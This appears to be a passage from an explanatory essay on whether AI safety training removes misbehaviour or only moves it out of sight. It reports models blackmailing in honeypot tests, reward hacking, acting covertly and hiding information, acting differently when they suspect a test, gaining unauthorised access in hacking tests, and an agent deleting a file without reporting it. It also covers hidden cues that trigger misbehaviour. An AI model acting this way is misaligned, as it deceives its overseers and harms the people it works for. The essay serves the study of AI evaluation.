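The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios very similar to the test, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not give in to the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%. In many of these transcripts the assistant simply ignored the temptation, so the researchers generated new ones in which it discussed the ethics of its choice. Training on those reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

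The training worked very well on the test itself, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of problems. Anthropic also used honeypot scenarios to train two models it released, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader safety training and no honeypots. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

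None of this shows that misbehaviour rose anywhere. Of the four possible outcomes when harm falls in one place, this is closest to the one in which harm elsewhere stays the same. The training did prevent some blackmail, although that may matter little if few real situations resemble the test.

The training made the remaining problems harder to see. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail was a symptom of a wider gap in Claude's safety training. Before the model was trained on the test, its blackmail rate gave some indication of how it would behave in other difficult situations. Training on the test removed the blackmail but left most of the gap, so the rate was no longer a useful warning. The IMO's measure of hydrocarbons in washwater has a similar weakness, because a sample can pass while containing toxic compounds that the usual list leaves out.

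A misleading score could also cause displacement through the people who rely on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does 1,000 tasks, of which 100 resemble the test, and misbehaves in 10% of both kinds. Training removes the 10 incidents in the test-like tasks and leaves the other 90. The better score then persuades customers to give the model twice as many tasks:

incidents after training = 2,000 tasks × 90% unlike the test × 10% = 180

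The training removed 10 incidents and the extra trust added 90, so the displacement ratio is 9. Nobody seems to have measured how often a good safety score leads people to supervise a model less.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations. The honeypots were agentic tasks, in which the model works through a job by itself using tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think this mismatch largely caused the blackmail.

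An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, published in November 2025, shows the same mismatch more directly. They studied models that had learned to "reward hack", or exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. These models had also begun to misbehave in ways unrelated to scoring. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts.

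*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training eliminated misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in agentic ones. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Even so, this is the opposite of displacement. If 70% remained in the worst agentic test, the training had removed about 30%, even though it included nothing like those tasks. The benefits spread, but much too weakly to make the models safe for agentic work.

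### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. They started from an effect called emergent misalignment. If developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, it may also start giving dangerous advice or praising Nazis in unrelated conversations.

Developers can suppress this effect by mixing the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, or changing the prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable in context. The researchers tried all three methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They then asked the models ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, and similar questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data.

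| Training | Model | Misbehaviour, ordinary questions | Misbehaviour, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
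| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

The cues were harmless. One model trained on the recipes gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were bad. For the models trained on insecure code and good chat, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

The last row is the most encouraging, and the closest to how a developer would repair a model after finding a problem. Misbehaviour was about ten times as common with the cue as without it, but still rare. In the original research on emergent misalignment, which used no good examples, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. The later training seems to have greatly reduced misbehaviour in both settings.

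These were small experiments with deliberately bad data, and the researchers chose cues they had reason to expect would work. The rates therefore don't measure how often a commercial model misbehaves. But the experiments do show that a model can score zero on one question and still have a problem that a slightly different question would reveal.

### A case where misbehaviour did rise

One safeguard in the same study, "inoculation prompting", produced something closer to displacement. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, hoping the model will link the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

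Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation with a dataset that can lead a model to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona. It has 3,000 harmless examples and 90 whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. When the researchers later used that format to ask GPT-4.1 models trained on this data for their name, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

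The researchers then trained ten new models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction at test time, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100%, far above the original 31%. Other instructions sometimes triggered the persona too, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

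Whether total harm rises depends on how often users write such a prompt. Suppose that inoculation lowers the rate from 31% to 0% in most conversations and raises it from 31% to 100% in the rest. If 1% of conversations contain the cue:

harm removed = 99% × 31 ≈ 30.7 per 100 conversations

harm added = 1% × 69 ≈ 0.7 per 100 conversations

The displacement ratio is about 0.02, and it would reach 1 only if the cue appeared in 31% of conversations. This calculation assumes that the cue would have made no difference without inoculation. That roughly matches the researchers' finding that such prompts had no consistent effect on models they had not inoculated.

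Inoculation is therefore still a clear improvement when the cue is one that users seldom write by accident. It is less safe if someone finds the cue and uses it on purpose, because they could then produce the behaviour almost every time.

The rise was also unusually large in this experiment. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar instructions brought it back. In other tests, the problem shrank when the researchers trained a model on its own answers or included its reasoning in the training data. Including reasoning cut bad answers under the cue from 18.4% to 3.1% in one test on DeepSeek-V3.1. Both conditions are closer to how Anthropic uses the method, which may explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues got better results.

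### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave well because something about a situation suggests that it is a test. Safety training could then improve its test score without changing how it behaves in real use, even if the test covers the right kind of misbehaviour.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study of this problem. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, sabotaging work or hiding relevant information from the user. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In a wide range of tests that differed from the training cases, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

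If those figures reflect real use, the training carried over extremely well. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and did so more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to say that the situation was a test, and more common when they altered it to say that the situation was real. OpenAI and Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that test awareness had caused part of the fall in covert actions.

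A rough calculation suggests that it did not cause all of it. Suppose that the training had no effect except to make o3 behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and that otherwise it still acted covertly 13% of the time. To score 0.4%, it would have to recognise nearly every test:

share of tests recognised = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 13 ≈ 97%

That seems unlikely, unless the model often recognises tests without mentioning it. A smaller effect is quite plausible. If o3's true rate of covert actions in real use were 2%, five times the measured rate, the training would still have prevented about 85% of them.

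Anthropic has also studied test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in work that the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* calls influential. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models that Anthropic trained on honeypots. Its near-zero blackmail rate may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise them, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

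A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of test awareness only while it remains honest. Other research has found that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

Test awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so the systems they broke into were real. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, so a hacking test could overstate how often it would attack them in ordinary use.

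### A public league table for cheating

Developers have more reason to train towards a test if customers can see the score. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers 17 safety benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

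| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These first scores can't reflect training towards the published tracker, because the models came out before it did. Later scores could, and a developer might not have to fix much. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. One narrow repair would move that model from the level of Anthropic's best models to the top of the table. The differences near the top are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

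Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating in small matters is a sign of worse problems where more is at stake. MacDiarmid and colleagues found some evidence for this in models that had learned to reward hack, which misbehaved more widely. But the honeypot experiments suggest that low-stakes cheating can stop predicting wider misbehaviour once developers train on the test. A cheating score of 62.8% is clearly a worry, but a low score is reassuring only if the developer lowered it by a method that also works outside the test.

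One way to check is to compare several tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AISI tested in July cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with its cyber filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the tracker's best performer, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

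The tracker's benchmarks also rank models differently. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. No single score is therefore a good summary of how safe a model is. These differences don't show that anybody trained towards a test, though, because a model can have uneven abilities for many reasons.

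### Can broader training solve the problem?

Developers could answer that narrow training is at fault, and that teaching a model general principles would improve its behaviour in situations no test covers. Kutasov and colleagues also provide the best evidence for this.

The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. In these conversations, the model faced no dilemma of its own and had no tools or opportunity to blackmail anyone. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypot tests to around 1%, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in the audits, where training on the test-like scenarios had made little difference.

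The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Training on unrevised answers gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, hardly better than no extra training, compared with 1% for revised answers.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They suspect that a model falls back on patterns from its original training data, including science fiction about dangerous AI, when safety training doesn't cover a situation. The stories would give it better patterns. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario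 had a name other than Claude.

These gains lasted through further training. The researchers put several versions of a smaller model through more reinforcement learning, and those first trained on the constitution stayed ahead. Varying the training also helped a little. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools.

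This is good evidence that safety training can improve behaviour well beyond the cases it contains, but it has limits. A blackmail rate of 19% is still very high. Anthropic ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models, using its own tests. The researchers also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores. Choosing the one that scores best is a mild form of training towards the test, even if the data looks nothing like it. The audits are a partial check on this, since the advice did well there too.

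Kutasov and colleagues say that fully aligning a leading model will take other methods besides these. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

### Can private tests solve it?

The other proposed remedy is to keep the test secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes its scores but not the test items, to keep the items out of training data. This should prevent a model from memorising the answers and a developer from fixing only the scenarios in the test.

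Keeping a test secret does less to stop a developer from training on similar scenarios. Anthropic's honeypot training used new scenarios that Claude had written, not the test itself, and it still lowered the test score without improving the audit results. Gray Swan publishes descriptions of what counts as cheating, along with results for each type of environment, and a developer could use these to write similar scenarios. Gray Swan also has to send its scenarios to the developer's servers to test a hosted model. The developer would have to keep those records out of its training data, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

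Another possible concern is that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. There is no sign that these sales have affected the scores. But the private evaluations give developers a legitimate way to practise on tests by the same company, and some of what they learn could help them on the public ones.

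A stronger safeguard is to keep some tests out of development. The audits in *Teaching Claude Why* were informative because the researchers had not designed the honeypot training around them. If a developer starts choosing its training data by audit score, the audits will gradually become less informative, and the developer will need new ones.

Even a test that nobody has trained towards can miss misbehaviour that depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues point out that testers who haven't seen the bad training data are unlikely to guess the cue, and that trying every possibility may be impractical. An outside tester would have little reason to ask about fishing trips, for example. The developer can search its own training data for suspicious examples and write questions that resemble them, but it also has the most to gain from a good score. Outside testers could do this more credibly if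 developers let them see the data, or at least told them which kinds of bad examples it contained.
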